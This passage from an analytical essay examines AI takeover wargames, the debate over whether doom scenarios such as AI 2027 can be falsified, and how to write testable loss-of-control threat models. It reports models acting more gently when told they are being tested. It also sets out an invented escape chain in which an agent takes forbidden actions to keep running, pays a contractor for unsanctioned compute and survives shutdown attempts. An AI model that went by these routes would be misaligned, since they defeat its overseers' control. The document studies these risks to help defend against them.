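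- Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding the sentence "You are tested for alignment with human values" cut the average from about 21 to 7, and every model's score fell.
- *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) fixed nine rounds of a crisis and varied only the language in which a model had to choose its tenth move. Some models recommended a strike far less often in Japanese than in English, according to *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026).

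Chupilkin's result is the most troublesome for takeover games, because a request to play an AI that escapes its developers looks very much like a test of alignment. A model that treats it as one may play more gently, so a mild performance isn't evidence that the model is safe or that Blue's defences are good. A white cell could run the same turn with several framings and see whether Red's plan changes.

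Direct comparisons with people are less common. Lamparth (2024) gave a fictional US–China crisis to teams drawn from 214 national security experts and to teams simulated by language models. According to a summary for the Carnegie Council (2024), the two groups' responses overlapped considerably, with some important exceptions. One model, told to avoid friendly casualties, opened fire and turned a standoff into a battle. Those models are long out of date, but the design is worth copying. A takeover game could give a human red team and an AI the same position and the same grants, then have referees rule on both plans without knowing which is which.

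### When a model's words become facts

The problem gets worse when a model also referees the game. Matlin (2026) argues in *Position: AI Is Not Ready for Strategic Conflicts* that when language models run an open-ended game, their output determines both what an actor attempts and what then becomes true in the simulated world.

Suppose the model playing Red writes, "The agent quietly moves to 400 servers in three countries." This is an order phrased as a result. If the refereeing model accepts it as part of the story, the AI now has 400 servers, though nobody has ruled on whether it could get them. Rubel calls this a hand wave, but a language model can produce one in any sentence, and the next turn will build on it.

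Matlin names five ways in which such games fail. In a takeover game, they might look like this:

- Decision laundering: a minister adopts a shutdown plan because "the wargame" supported it, when a model made the choice that mattered.
- Adjudication opacity: nobody can work out afterwards why the AI got past the identity check.
- Role collapse: one model plays the rogue AI, the cloud company and the government, and all three start to reason alike.
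- Escalation through adjudication: Blue suspends one account, and the referee's account of the consequences turns this into a national blackout.
- Failure of strategic imagination: Red follows a familiar plot and never tries the route that would have worked.

A designer can prevent some of this by keeping the record of the world separate from what the players write. *When the Plan Changes* (2026) describes a test environment in which the simulation holds the authoritative state of the world, while each actor sees only part of it and keeps its own plan. In the server example, the record would show 50 servers, and Red's sentence would count as a request for 350 more until a rule or a person approved it.

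Someone still has to judge whether the request succeeds, and models have weaknesses there too. *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds* (2026) had an AI agent play the board game Diplomacy against six opponents, once in the real game engine and once in a language model that predicted what would happen. When the model was not given the opponents' moves, plans looked more successful in its predictions than they were in the engine. A referee who has both teams' orders has an easier task, and the models that the researchers had trained to make these predictions made far smaller errors when given the other players' moves. Even then, Epstein found that an AI referee ruling freely may rule differently on about one action in seven when run a second time.

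Matlin concludes that no game using language models should inform planning, policy or crisis response without an auditable safety case, meaning a documented argument, open to inspection, that the game is safe for that purpose. For now, Matlin would use such games only to test AI systems that influence decisions. League and Dawson would judge AI players against human play instead of perfection, and human white cells can be opaque and unimaginative too. Matlin's standard seems about right for a model that makes unreviewed rulings on which the game's results depend, but too strict for one that only proposes moves, since people can check each move before it counts.

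### Cheap runs and unfamiliar moves

The best argument for AI players is that they can play many more games than people can. League and Dawson estimate that they allow hundreds of runs in hours, while human games might take months to reach a few dozen. CSIS's *It Is Time to Democratize Wargaming Using Generative AI* adds that ordinary games are expensive and that the opening scenario limits what players can discover. If a crisis game starts with China mobilised and American forces out of position, China always wins. With AI players, a white cell could try fifty openings to a takeover game, including some written by a sceptic.

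Models may also find moves that people miss, and this comes closest to answering the original objection. Checking a plan is often easier than thinking of it. A model could propose 500 ways around a cloud company's payment review, and a fraud investigator could pick out the dozen that are new to her and test them. The model doesn't need to be a realistic rogue AI for those routes to be useful.

There is little evidence yet that models have this kind of imagination in wargames. League and Dawson hope for original strategies, but their example of one comes from *Star Trek*. In their Napoleonic games, France invaded Russia in 1812 every time, whatever else had happened. A model trained on *AI 2027* and similar stories could repeat a takeover in the same way, and five hundred repetitions would look like five hundred independent routes to the same ending. The white cell can check for this by closing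 the familiar route before play and seeing whether Red still tries to use it.

### Results that survive the objection

How much a result proves depends on what Red received in advance:

| | The takeover fails | The takeover succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| Modest grants | Weak evidence, because a more capable AI might have found a way | Strong evidence of a hole in the defence, since a more capable AI could use it too |
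| Generous grants | Strong evidence that the defence holds against those abilities | Weak evidence, because the grants may have decided the result |

"Modest" should mean abilities already measured in existing systems, or only slightly beyond them. As AI improves, a grant that was generous one year may be modest the next, and an old game that ended in takeover becomes more worrying.

What we can learn from a failed takeover also depends on why it failed. If Red lost because its player never thought of bribing a technician, a cleverer opponent would probably have won. But suppose Red needed eight hours to copy its files over the only available line, and Blue had standing orders to cut that line after two. Better planning cannot speed up the line, so the scenario's author has to explain how the AI would get another one or delay the cut. A second game can test that explanation.

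## Can published takeover scenarios be refuted?

A written takeover scenario has no blue team or referee. Critics can look for flaws in its argument or wait for events to contradict it, but some doubt that its authors would accept either kind of refutation. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) make this charge most directly in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*. They work at Mechanize, an AI company, and say its critics expect its work to destroy the world, so they have a stake in the answer.

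### The charge

Their target is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It argues that AI systems trained by anything like current methods will develop alien preferences and kill everyone once they are strong enough. One of its three parts is a story about a fictional AI called Sable.

Barnett and colleagues accept that it would be unreasonable to demand a real hostile superintelligence as evidence. They ask instead for a theory that also makes predictions about today's weaker systems, and they call a theory that makes no such predictions "functionally unfalsifiable". When an AI behaves well, Yudkowsky and Soares can answer that its developers trained it to seem friendly. Barnett and colleagues compare this answer to suspecting that a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office plans to poison everyone. The comparison is a little unfair,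 because we have long experience with coworkers and hardly any with powerful AI.

The essay's second complaint doesn't fit well with its first. Barnett and colleagues write that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, "as Y&S's theory would most naturally predict". If the theory predicts that people would catch such plots, it can be tested, and so far it has done badly.

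*Mechanize Work's essay on Unfalsifiable Doom*, a point-by-point reply by a commenter who signs as S.K., suggests that AI systems may not attempt a takeover unless they know they could succeed. This could explain away any amount of good behaviour if it had no further implications, but it also implies that attempts should become more common as systems grow more capable and better informed about their own abilities. Researchers could give a series of models believable chances to escape and count the attempts. If the stronger models recognised their chances and still tried no more often than the weaker ones, that would be evidence against S.K.'s explanation.

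A test is also only useful if the two sides predict different results. People who expect AI to take over and people who expect it to become just as capable but stay obedient both predict rising test scores, so rising scores favour neither view. The lack of a decisive test is therefore as much a problem for the sceptics' view as for the takeover view.

### The stronger player and the many routes

Yudkowsky and Soares have a reply that does not depend on any story. They write that a superintelligence must never try to kill us "because it would succeed", which is the argument about the amateur and the chess grandmaster again. Chess ratings make that argument precise. If one player's rating is higher by d points, their expected score per game is

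expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

The Elo formula predicts that a player rated 400 points above an opponent will score about 0.91 per game on average, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. The formula doesn't predict individual moves, but it can still be refuted, because anyone can have two such players play a hundred games and average the scores.

But the ratings come from games already played, and the formula assumes that both players start with all their pieces. A grandmaster who gives up a queen may well lose to a good amateur. An AI system would also start at a disadvantage, since people own its servers and power supply. The reply supports the general claim that a sufficiently more capable system would probably win a contest decided by ability. It doesn't show how much more capable the system must be, and it doesn't support the story of Sable or any other particular story.

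The claim that a superintelligence would defeat us can also be true by definition, if "superintelligence" means a system that would defeat us. In the same passage, Yudkowsky and Soares make a different claim that events could contradict. They say engineers can test their methods only while AI is weak, and those methods must then work on the first try once it is strong. Barnett and colleagues answer that AI will pass through a long middle stage. Their example is Microsoft, which would be hard to switch off but can't take over the world. If AI systems spend years at that stage while engineers find and fix their failures, Yudkowsky and Soares will have been wrong about the single try, whereas Barnett and colleagues will have been wrong if the stage lasts only weeks.

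The other common reply is that many routes lead to the same result, so refuting one changes little. In episode 50 of the podcast *AXRP* (2026), Eli Lifland, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, explains that the team chose what it thought most likely on the big questions and then had to fill in details that were individually unlikely. He recalls giving a probability of perhaps 10 or 20 per cent to the specific goals that the scenario's AI systems end up with.

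That is a fair defence of a detail, but the author still has to say what the alternatives are. Suppose the goals in the story have a 15 per cent chance and lead to takeover. If the other goals that lead to takeover add up to 30 per cent, the total is 45 per cent. If they add up to 80 per cent, it is 95 per cent. The story would read the same in both cases, so a reader can't tell from it which total the author believes. If the author lists the other goals or routes, critics can dispute them and look for steps that all the routes share, because blocking a shared step blocks every route.

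### Predictions in *AI 2027* that events could contradict

*AI 2027* is a better test of the charge than the story of Sable, because it contains dates and numbers. Its story begins in mid-2025 and reaches full automation of programming in early 2027 and superintelligence by the end of that year. Kokotajlo and colleagues say their goal is "predictive accuracy", and they planned to pay thousands of dollars in prizes for the best alternative scenarios.

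Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, compared the first part of the story with events. Six months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added results for 2026. These are some of the clearer cases:

| Prediction | What happened |
|---|---|
| AI scores 85% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by mid-2025 | The best score was 74.5% |
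| The leading company earns $18 billion a year by late 2025 | OpenAI reached about $20 billion |
| A leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| The leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals in late 2025 | The top US companies were 0 to 2 months apart |
| China merges its AI projects in mid-2026 and gives priority to computing power | No sign of this by August 2026 |

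A theory that could accommodate anything would not have produced this table. The charge of unfalsifiability fails against this part of *AI 2027*.

It has more force against the scenario's ending. The predictions that the authors have graded mostly concern capability, money and computing power, and those could come true whether the AI is obedient or hostile. Whether AI systems deceive their makers and take power from them depends on later steps, several of them political. *Forecasting alpha is running out* (Nardo, 2026) finds that the technical forecasts in *What 2026 Looks Like*, an earlier scenario by Kokotajlo, held up, while its political, geopolitical and cultural ones mostly did not. The missed prediction about China fits that pattern. A good record of predicting test scores is therefore weak evidence that the same author can predict how governments would respond to a rogue AI.

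### How the authors graded themselves

For each number, Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated the real rate of change as a percentage of the rate in the scenario, so 50 per cent means half as fast as predicted. In the scenario, scores on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 points, from 72 to 85. The real scores rose 2.5 points, about a fifth of the predicted pace. Overall, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress in 2025 was about 65 per cent of the scenario's pace.

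The authors graded their own work and could have chosen a flattering method, but they chose one that gave a lower result. A plain average over the 15 individual predictions gave 75 per cent. Seven of those predictions concerned computing power, and the authors did not want that subject to dominate. They averaged by category instead, which produced figures between 58 and 66 per cent.

They also reported a mistake of their own. The scenario's supporting material included a graph forecasting the length of programming tasks AI could complete. In June 2025, *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models*, by the pseudonymous critic titotal, attacked the mathematics behind the forecast, and the AI 2027 team conceded that the graph did not represent their model's typical output. AI was at 104 per cent of the pace predicted by a corrected curve, but 66 per cent of the pace predicted by the published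 one. Lifland and Kokotajlo reported both figures, as a white cell should when it corrects a ruling.

The August 2026 grading is less reassuring. It put the pace at 70 to 90 per cent, but the calculation left out some older predictions, including the mid-2025 test scores, on which the scenario had done badly. The authors disclosed this but didn't publish the result for both selections, so a reader can't tell how much of the improvement came from faster progress and how much from the new selection.

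Their largest error was about how much the public cares about AI. The survey they had chosen to measure this showed no increase, and they wondered whether they should have chosen a better one, since AI seemed to them much more prominent than a year before. They may be right, but people usually question a measure only after it contradicts their prediction. They left the error on the record, so questioning the survey did no harm.

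A more serious problem is that expressing the result as a pace allows a wrong prediction to be treated as a late one. The scenario allowed about 21 months from publication to the start of 2027, when runaway acceleration in AI research begins. At 65 per cent of the pace, that takes 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months, and the date moves to the end of 2027. At 20 per cent, it moves to 2034. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* sets out the method, which includes a check on whether events are "veering off in a different direction entirely", but it gives no figure for how slow progress would have to be before the scenario counted as wrong. A sentence such as "below 40 per cent at the end of 2026, we will withdraw it" would have been enough.

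### The forecasts since publication

A quiet 2027 would not by itself refute the scenario *AI 2027*, despite its title, because 2027 was only the single year that its authors thought most likely. Their medians, the dates by which they gave even odds of arrival, were later. A forecaster can think 2027 likelier than any other single year and still put most of the probability on the years after it.

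Newspapers mixed up the two. Several reported a dramatic delay by comparing the old most likely year with a new median. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* corrects them, and accepts some responsibility for not having displayed the medians more prominently. It lists the authors' past medians for AI that matches top experts at virtually all mental tasks:

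| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 (publication) | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |

Most of these changes come with a reason, but the reasons vary in quality. In December 2024 Lifland moved his date earlier, partly because AI systems had scored better than he expected on a test of research skills. In July 2025 he moved it later, after corrections to the model and a study in which AI tools had slowed programmers down. But he writes that he forgets exactly why he made two changes in 2024, and he suspects that one came partly from spending time with people who expected AI sooner. This is a good argument for recording the reasons for each change when it is made.

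In 2026 the dates moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in April, reports that Kokotajlo's median forecast for an AI that could replace a company's programmers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The August update made only small changes.

The largest revision came on 10 November, when Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. This is an AI so good that a company would rather dismiss all its human researchers than work without AI, even if the company could hire the best people in the world. Less than three months earlier, Kokotajlo, who expected such an AI soonest, had given only a 50 per cent chance that one would arrive before 2029. The November forecasts also gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would surpass top experts at virtually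 everything before 2028.

They tied this to evidence from a report on Anthropic by METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, METR spent 11 weeks looking at internal data and interviewing staff. It estimated that since October 2025 Anthropic's models had been gaining points on a combined set of tests 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Different assumptions about how hard the test questions were gave results from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that by October 2026 AI might account for about 80 per cent of the extra speed.

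If 80 per cent of the extra 0.9 comes from AI, then AI alone has raised the pace to 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7 times the old one. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure, and calculate that it puts reality five months ahead of *AI 2027*. But the 80 per cent is a guess, and if AI accounted for only half of the extra speed, the figure would be 1.45. METR also concluded that growth in the computing power used for training could not explain the change, but the public version of its report leaves out the evidence.

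Lifland and colleagues acknowledged that their model had done badly. Even its most aggressive version, with Kokotajlo's settings, had given less than a 4 per cent chance to a speed-up of 1.7 or more by November. They considered several explanations and reached no firm conclusion. They still used the same model for one of their new forecasts, keeping only the simulated futures that matched METR's figure. The median arrival date in those was February 2027. This method assumes that the model is sound and that the world took one of its less likely paths. If the model is wrong, the matching futures may not help predict what comes next. Simpler projections that don't use the full model gave dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028, so the broad conclusion does not depend on this method.

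The authors announced their revisions in both directions, mostly explained them, and usually connected them to evidence. This is a good record by the standards for a fair correction, and much better than the charge of unfalsifiability suggests. Two changes weaken it. The main milestone has moved from an AI that replaces programmers to one that replaces researchers, so outsiders can't easily compare successive updates. Since August, the forecasts have also applied only if development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This condition is reasonable because a government could slow development. But the authors are also campaigning for a slowdown, and even a modest delay could later excuse a missed date. They could fix that now by specifying how long a delay would have to be to count.

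Others thought the revision went too far. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50 per cent. He complains that many people were correcting an earlier failure to update, because the companies' own statements about their pace should have changed their views months before METR's report did. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes the more basic objection that METR measured progress towards automating AI research, and its report contains no evidence about whether automated research would quickly lead to an AI that beats experts at everything else. The sceptics he has in mind mostly dispute that second step.

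### RAND's search for a counterexample

Events can prove *AI 2027* wrong. For RAND's 2025 report *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, researchers instead tried to refute by argument a hypothesis they believed. The hypothesis was that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat to humanity, so one good counterexample would refute it. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes this approach in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American.

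The team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls the study a wargame, but it had no opposing players. The researchers put aside the question of whether an AI would want to kill everyone and asked only whether it could. They set a high bar, the death of every human being, and worked through three means:

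- **Nuclear weapons.** Even if an AI launched all of the world's 12,000 or more warheads, some people would survive. The fires would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there are too few warheads to contaminate all usable farmland.
- **Pathogens.** A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. But a combination of engineered pathogens could probably kill nearly everyone. The AI would still have to reach the communities that had isolated themselves.
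- **Changing the climate.** Carbon dioxide would not be enough. A few hundred megatons of much stronger greenhouse gases, less than the mass of plastic that people make each year, would leave nowhere on Earth habitable. The AI would have to get them manufactured without inspectors noticing.

The team expected to find no threat but found two that it couldn't dismiss. The report, as quoted in The Sociable, describes this as "a potential falsification of our hypothesis". The researchers could have defended the hypothesis by relying on the word "conclusively", since almost any account of an unprecedented event can be called inconclusive, but they didn't. Vermeer concludes that extinction would be very hard to bring about but that it is not absurd to think AI could do it.

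They also identified four things the AI would need whichever route it took: the objective of causing extinction, control of the key physical systems, the ability to win people's help and hide its actions for long enough, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. The "many routes" reply requires a list like this, because showing that an AI would always fail at one of the four would rule out all three routes.

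The study's three cases can't rule out a fourth, and humanity could survive a nuclear war but still end up under an AI's control. The Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* argues that an AI that already ruled the world would have many simple ways to cause extinction. It could order some people to kill others, or have a small group build weapons under a false pretext, and it would have billions of years to finish. This is a reasonable criticism of using extinction to measure danger, but it assumes that the AI has already taken over, which is the step most sceptics dispute. The unlimited deadline also makes the claim impossible to refute, since extinction could always come later.

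### Sceptics whose limits have moved

Recent events have also counted against some sceptics' predictions. In 2025, Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* stated that language models "show no signs of the exponential improvements characteristic of 2022 and 2023". It cited GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model that was only a modest advance. By METR's estimate, progress at Anthropic began to speed up that October, and within about a year the pace had nearly doubled. The statement was defensible as a description of early 2025 but turned out to be a poor reason to expect a plateau.

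Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored 18 months of forecasts and found that the general public and superforecasters, people with the best records on geopolitical questions, had underestimated AI the most. Company leaders had been slightly too optimistic. Todd had argued in March 2025 that human-level AI by 2030 was a serious possibility, but he was too cautious as well. He had expected AI to score 32 per cent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but models reached 94 per cent by September.

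The errors went in both directions. Lifland and Kokotajlo cite a survey in which forecasters expected a score of 88 per cent on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025, but the actual score was 81. The same forecasters underestimated AI companies' combined revenue by about half. A sceptic who doubted the predicted test scores at the start of 2025 was right that year and deserves credit for it.

Being wrong about a limit on AI is no worse than being wrong about a date, but a sceptic who is wrong should revise the claim openly. According to Mowshowitz, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, an open revision like those the *AI 2027* team makes. Tadepalli first endorsed METR's findings and then explained in public why he had become less comfortable with them. A sceptic who instead moves quietly from "AI can't do research" to "research was never the hard part" is protecting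 the position from refutation, as Popper accused the Marxists of doing.

Some current claims allow that move. *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026), published on 27 September 2026, makes a sceptical case about AI that improves itself. METR's report appeared less than six weeks later. Whether it counts against Naam's case depends on how fast progress must be to qualify as an explosion, and readers can't settle that unless both sides agree on a number. Barnett and colleagues have a similar problem. They argue that developers make AI safer by releasing it, observing faults and fixing them, and they cite how much more controllable models became between GPT-1 and GPT-5. That is legitimate evidence, but they accuse others of accommodating every observation, so they should specify what failure of control would change their own minds.

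The objection about the second step, from automated AI research to general superiority, would be easy to make refutable. Its supporters think progress will slow because data from outside AI research are hard to collect. They could choose ten tasks now that depend on such data, such as running a hospital ward or negotiating a trade agreement, and predict on how many of them AI will still do worse than experts a year after it takes over AI research. If AI did at least as well as experts on all ten, supporters could not reasonably defend the objection by proposing ten new tasks.

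## How can a loss-of-control threat model be written so that it can fail?

A threat model can fail if its author writes down beforehand what would count against each step. That is easier for forecasts of capability and revenue, like those in *AI 2027*, than for claims that an AI would turn on its makers or that people would fail to stop it. An author can make those steps testable too by filling in seven entries for each one:

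1. the step itself, worded so that two people who disagree about AI would agree on whether it had happened
2. the conditions that have to hold first
3. the capabilities it assumes, and whether anyone has measured them in an existing system
4. the defenders' likely response, including who acts, on what signal and how soon
5. the odds that the step happens if all the earlier ones have, and the evidence for that number
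6. the result that would defeat the step
7. a dated record of every change and the reason for it.

The following example, including its odds, is invented. It covers the period to the end of 2029 because, without a deadline, a year without incidents could never count against it.

| Step | Odds if the earlier steps have happened | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. A developer lets a highly capable AI agent run code and use the internet without approving each action | 0.8 | Developers keep a person in charge of every action by such agents |
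| 2. The agent takes forbidden actions in order to keep running | 0.6 | In realistic tests, such agents let people stop them |
| 3. The agent gets computing power that its developer does not control | 0.5 | Cloud companies catch nearly all test accounts |
| 4. A copy is still running thirty days after someone raises the alarm | 0.5 | Drills find and stop every copy sooner |
| 5. People cannot regain control except at extreme cost | 0.4 | Companies can shut down the affected servers at a cost they can bear |

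The full entry for step 3 could describe an agent that pays a contractor to open a cloud account. The condition is that the agent can spend money. The assumed capability is managing a paid helper for several weeks, which nobody has measured. The defenders are the cloud company's payments staff, who review large new accounts within a day. If the odds of 0.5 are one fraud investigator's guess, the author should say so. The route fails if the staff catch at least 18 of 20 harmless accounts that volunteers open in the same way.

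The author has to choose the 18 before the test, or they could call any result a near miss. A sceptic who expects someone to switch the agent off should fill in the fourth entry just as precisely.

### Multiplying the odds

The chance that all five steps happen is 0.8 × 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.048, or 4.8 per cent. This is correct only if each number is the chance of that step given that the earlier steps have happened.

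To see why, suppose that half of the agents that might reach step 3 are strong and half are weak. A strong agent has an 80 per cent chance of passing each of steps 3 and 4, and a weak one has a 20 per cent chance. Averaged over all the agents, the chance of passing each step is 50 per cent, and multiplying the two averages gives 25 per cent. But the true chance of passing both steps is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 34 per cent. Most agents that pass step 3 are strong, so the probability used for step 4 should be 0.34 ÷ 0.5, or 68 per cent. The total would then be 6.5 per cent instead of 4.8.

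Suppose a critic points out that the contractor plan may well fail. The author adds a second route, in which the agent uses computers at a business that already employs it, and gives this route a 0.3 probability of working if the first fails. This raises the probability of step 3 to 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.65 and the total to 6.2 per cent.

If the author instead replies that the AI would certainly find another way, step 3 gets a probability of 1 and the total doubles to 9.6 per cent, even though the critic found a weakness in the scenario.

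Even 6.2 per cent may be too high. A failed first attempt could alert the defenders and reduce the probability at step 4 from 0.5 to 0.3 for an agent that needs the second route. The total would then be 0.48 × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.15 × 0.3) × 0.4, or about 5.7 per cent.

The 0.65 also applies only while nobody knows whether the contractor plan works. If the cloud company runs the test and catches 19 of the 20 accounts, the author has to lower the odds of the first route. Leaving aside the effect of an early alert, the record of changes might look like this:

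| Date | Change | Reason | Step 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | First version | | 0.5 | 4.8% |
| 15 February | Second route added, with odds of 0.3 if the first fails | A critic doubted the first route | 0.65 | 6.2% |
| 10 March | First route cut from 0.5 to 0.05 | Staff caught 19 of 20 test accounts | 0.335 | 3.2% |

The second route has saved the scenario from a failed test, but the scenario is now less likely than the first version.

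Whole scenarios can be alternatives too. Suppose the author has ten versions that differ only from step 3 onwards, each with a total probability of 4.8 per cent. All ten need steps 1 and 2, which have a combined probability of 0.48, so only the later steps can be independent. In each version, those later steps have a combined probability of 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1. The chance that at least one version happens is therefore 0.48 × (1 − 0.9¹⁰), or 31 per cent, and it can never exceed 48 per cent, however many versions the author adds. Treating the ten versions as fully independent would overstate the chance as 1 − 0.952¹⁰, or 39 per cent.

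In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) similarly warn that analysts may count routes with a common cause more than once. They study how smaller wars might increase the dangers from AI. They break the risks of great-power war and terrorism into factors to multiply, but refuse to do so for loss of control because they think it would produce "false precision".

They have a point about the total, which would be 1.7 per cent if every number in the example were 0.1 lower and 11.3 per cent if every number were 0.1 higher. Comparisons between versions are more reliable. Raising step 3 from 0.5 to 0.65 multiplies the total by 1.3, whatever the other four numbers are, as long as the change does not affect them. An author who has no confidence in the 4.8 per cent can still use the chain to find out by what factor a fix would change the total.

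### The multiple-stage fallacy

Some people think that splitting a risk into a long chain of steps makes it look smaller than it is, an error Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the multiple-stage fallacy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* quotes his argument that anyone who refuses to assign very high probabilities to individual steps can make almost anything look impossible.

Its example is Donald Trump's campaign for the Republican nomination in 2016. In late March, prediction markets gave him a 75 per cent chance, or roughly an 80 per cent chance of winning enough delegates and then a 90 per cent chance of getting through the convention. A forecaster who had read a lot about overconfidence might have hesitated to write down 90 per cent, but a lower number would have made the total too low.

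Yudkowsky's main complaint is that people don't condition the odds of each stage on the earlier stages having succeeded. In a passage quoted in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, he suspects that the statistician Nate Silver judged Trump's later contests using the beliefs Silver already held, rather than those he would hold after watching Trump win all the earlier ones. Yudkowsky adds that even people who know this rule adjust too little when the earlier success is only imaginary.

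Step 5 of the example is open to this criticism. By then the agent has escaped and survived a thirty-day search, so the defenders in that world must be weaker, or the agent stronger, than most people now expect. Someone who pictures today's cloud companies and governments at their best will probably underestimate the odds of step 5.

Splitting a step can also lower the total by accident. Suppose the author divides step 1 into building the agent and giving it access. Each half must have a probability of about 0.89 to keep the combined probability at 0.8. An author who is uncomfortable going above 0.8 would write 0.8 for both, and the total would drop from 4.8 to 3.8 per cent even though the scenario had not changed.

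But multiplying conditional probabilities is a valid way to get the total, so if the total is too low, at least one of the probabilities must be too low or the chain must leave out other routes. The objector should identify the step or the missing route, because someone could reject any chain by citing the fallacy alone.

Listing several routes to takeover can produce the opposite error, an estimate that is too high. Ten independent routes at 5 per cent each give about a 40 per cent chance that at least one succeeds, even though 5 per cent may seem modest for any one route. People who are reluctant to assign very low probabilities to individual routes overestimate the combined probability, just as people who are reluctant to assign very high probabilities to the steps in a chain underestimate the chance of the whole chain.

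One useful check is to have someone estimate the probability of the whole scenario before seeing the steps. If that person says 20 per cent and multiplying the step probabilities gives 4.8 per cent, they and whoever estimated the steps can go through them to find where they disagree, without assuming that either figure is the better one.

### What existing frameworks and laws supply

Recent work on loss of control already covers some of the seven entries. The *Loss of Control Playbook*, by Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research, helps most with the conditions. It recommends recording an AI system's deployment context, affordances (the resources and opportunities it has to affect the world) and permissions. For step 1 of the example, an author might record that the agent does AI research, can reach the internet and may spend money without approval.

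The Playbook also helps define the outcome. According to Apollo Research's summary, *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), the team reviewed 130 publications and extracted 12 concrete scenarios. They compared these by severity and by how hard the harm would be to stop, using economic damage as a rough measure of both. From this they derived three degrees of loss of control. A "deviation" is fairly easy to contain, "bounded" loss of control can be contained, but perhaps at great cost, and "strict" loss of control is permanent, as in human extinction. Stix and colleagues leave out scenarios in which people survive but lose their power, so anyone writing about takeover has to define that outcome separately.

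The Playbook gives no odds for its scenarios and doesn't specify which capabilities would be enough to cause them. It argues that society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which one malfunction could set off a disaster, and that society is then very unlikely to avoid a loss-of-control threat forever. Apollo Research calls the quiet period before a disaster "suspended" loss of control, and describes each change to the systems or their uses as another chance for disaster.

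This claim may be right, but no period without a disaster could count against it. Adding a yearly probability would make it testable. If the chance of a disaster were 10 per cent a year, there would be only a 35 per cent chance of going ten years without one, and only a 12 per cent chance of going twenty.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* is more useful on the defenders' response. Its author, Ross Gruetzemacher, also co-wrote the study of Intelligence Rising. He distinguishes accidental loss of control, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to follow, from adversarial loss of control, in which an AI deliberately resists. He proposes handling accidents with automatic circuit-breakers, like the halts that stop trading on a stock exchange. His measures against adversarial AI escalate through three classes, from closer monitoring to shutting down networks to cutting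 off electricity.

Gruetzemacher distinguishes containing an AI from eliminating the threat, because a contained AI could return when the emergency measures end. An author could therefore count step 4 as defeated only if no copy reappears after normal service resumes. If a government stops the agent by cutting off a country's electricity, people regain control, but the blackout does extreme damage, so step 5 has happened even though the response worked.

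The paper sets aside how people would detect and verify an incident. Gruetzemacher argues that a response should work even when detection is poor, but the thirty days in step 4 start only when somebody raises the alarm. Anyone writing a threat model needs evidence from other sources about how long it takes to raise the alarm.

Apollo Research's *A Loss of Control Threat Map for AI Research and Development* (2026) covers a single use of AI, companies' automation of their own research, and traces how it could lead to loss of control. The Institute for Security and Technology's *AI Loss of Control Risk* comes closer to stating results in advance, with five warning levels. Level 0 applies only if nobody has observed any indicator of loss of control in research, testing or production, so one confirmed observation would refute a claim that the world is at Level 0.

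Lawmakers have also begun to ask companies for some of this work. Stix and colleagues write that California's Senate Bill 53 includes loss of control among the "critical safety incidents" that developers of the most advanced AI should identify, respond to and report. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats it as a systemic risk that companies must assess and mitigate. In the US Senate, Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal have introduced a bill that would have the Department of Energy evaluate how likely loss-of-control scenarios are.

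A regulator could check much more in a company's risk assessment if it were written as numbered steps, with results that would disprove them, than if it were a page of general concerns. Incident reports could help with the evidence entry, especially if companies also reported how often similar systems ran without an incident. The definition of loss of control also affects when the example qualifies. The Hawley–Blumenthal bill includes an AI that merely operates beyond the scope its designers intended, so the example would meet its definition at step 2, long before anyone had trouble regaining control.

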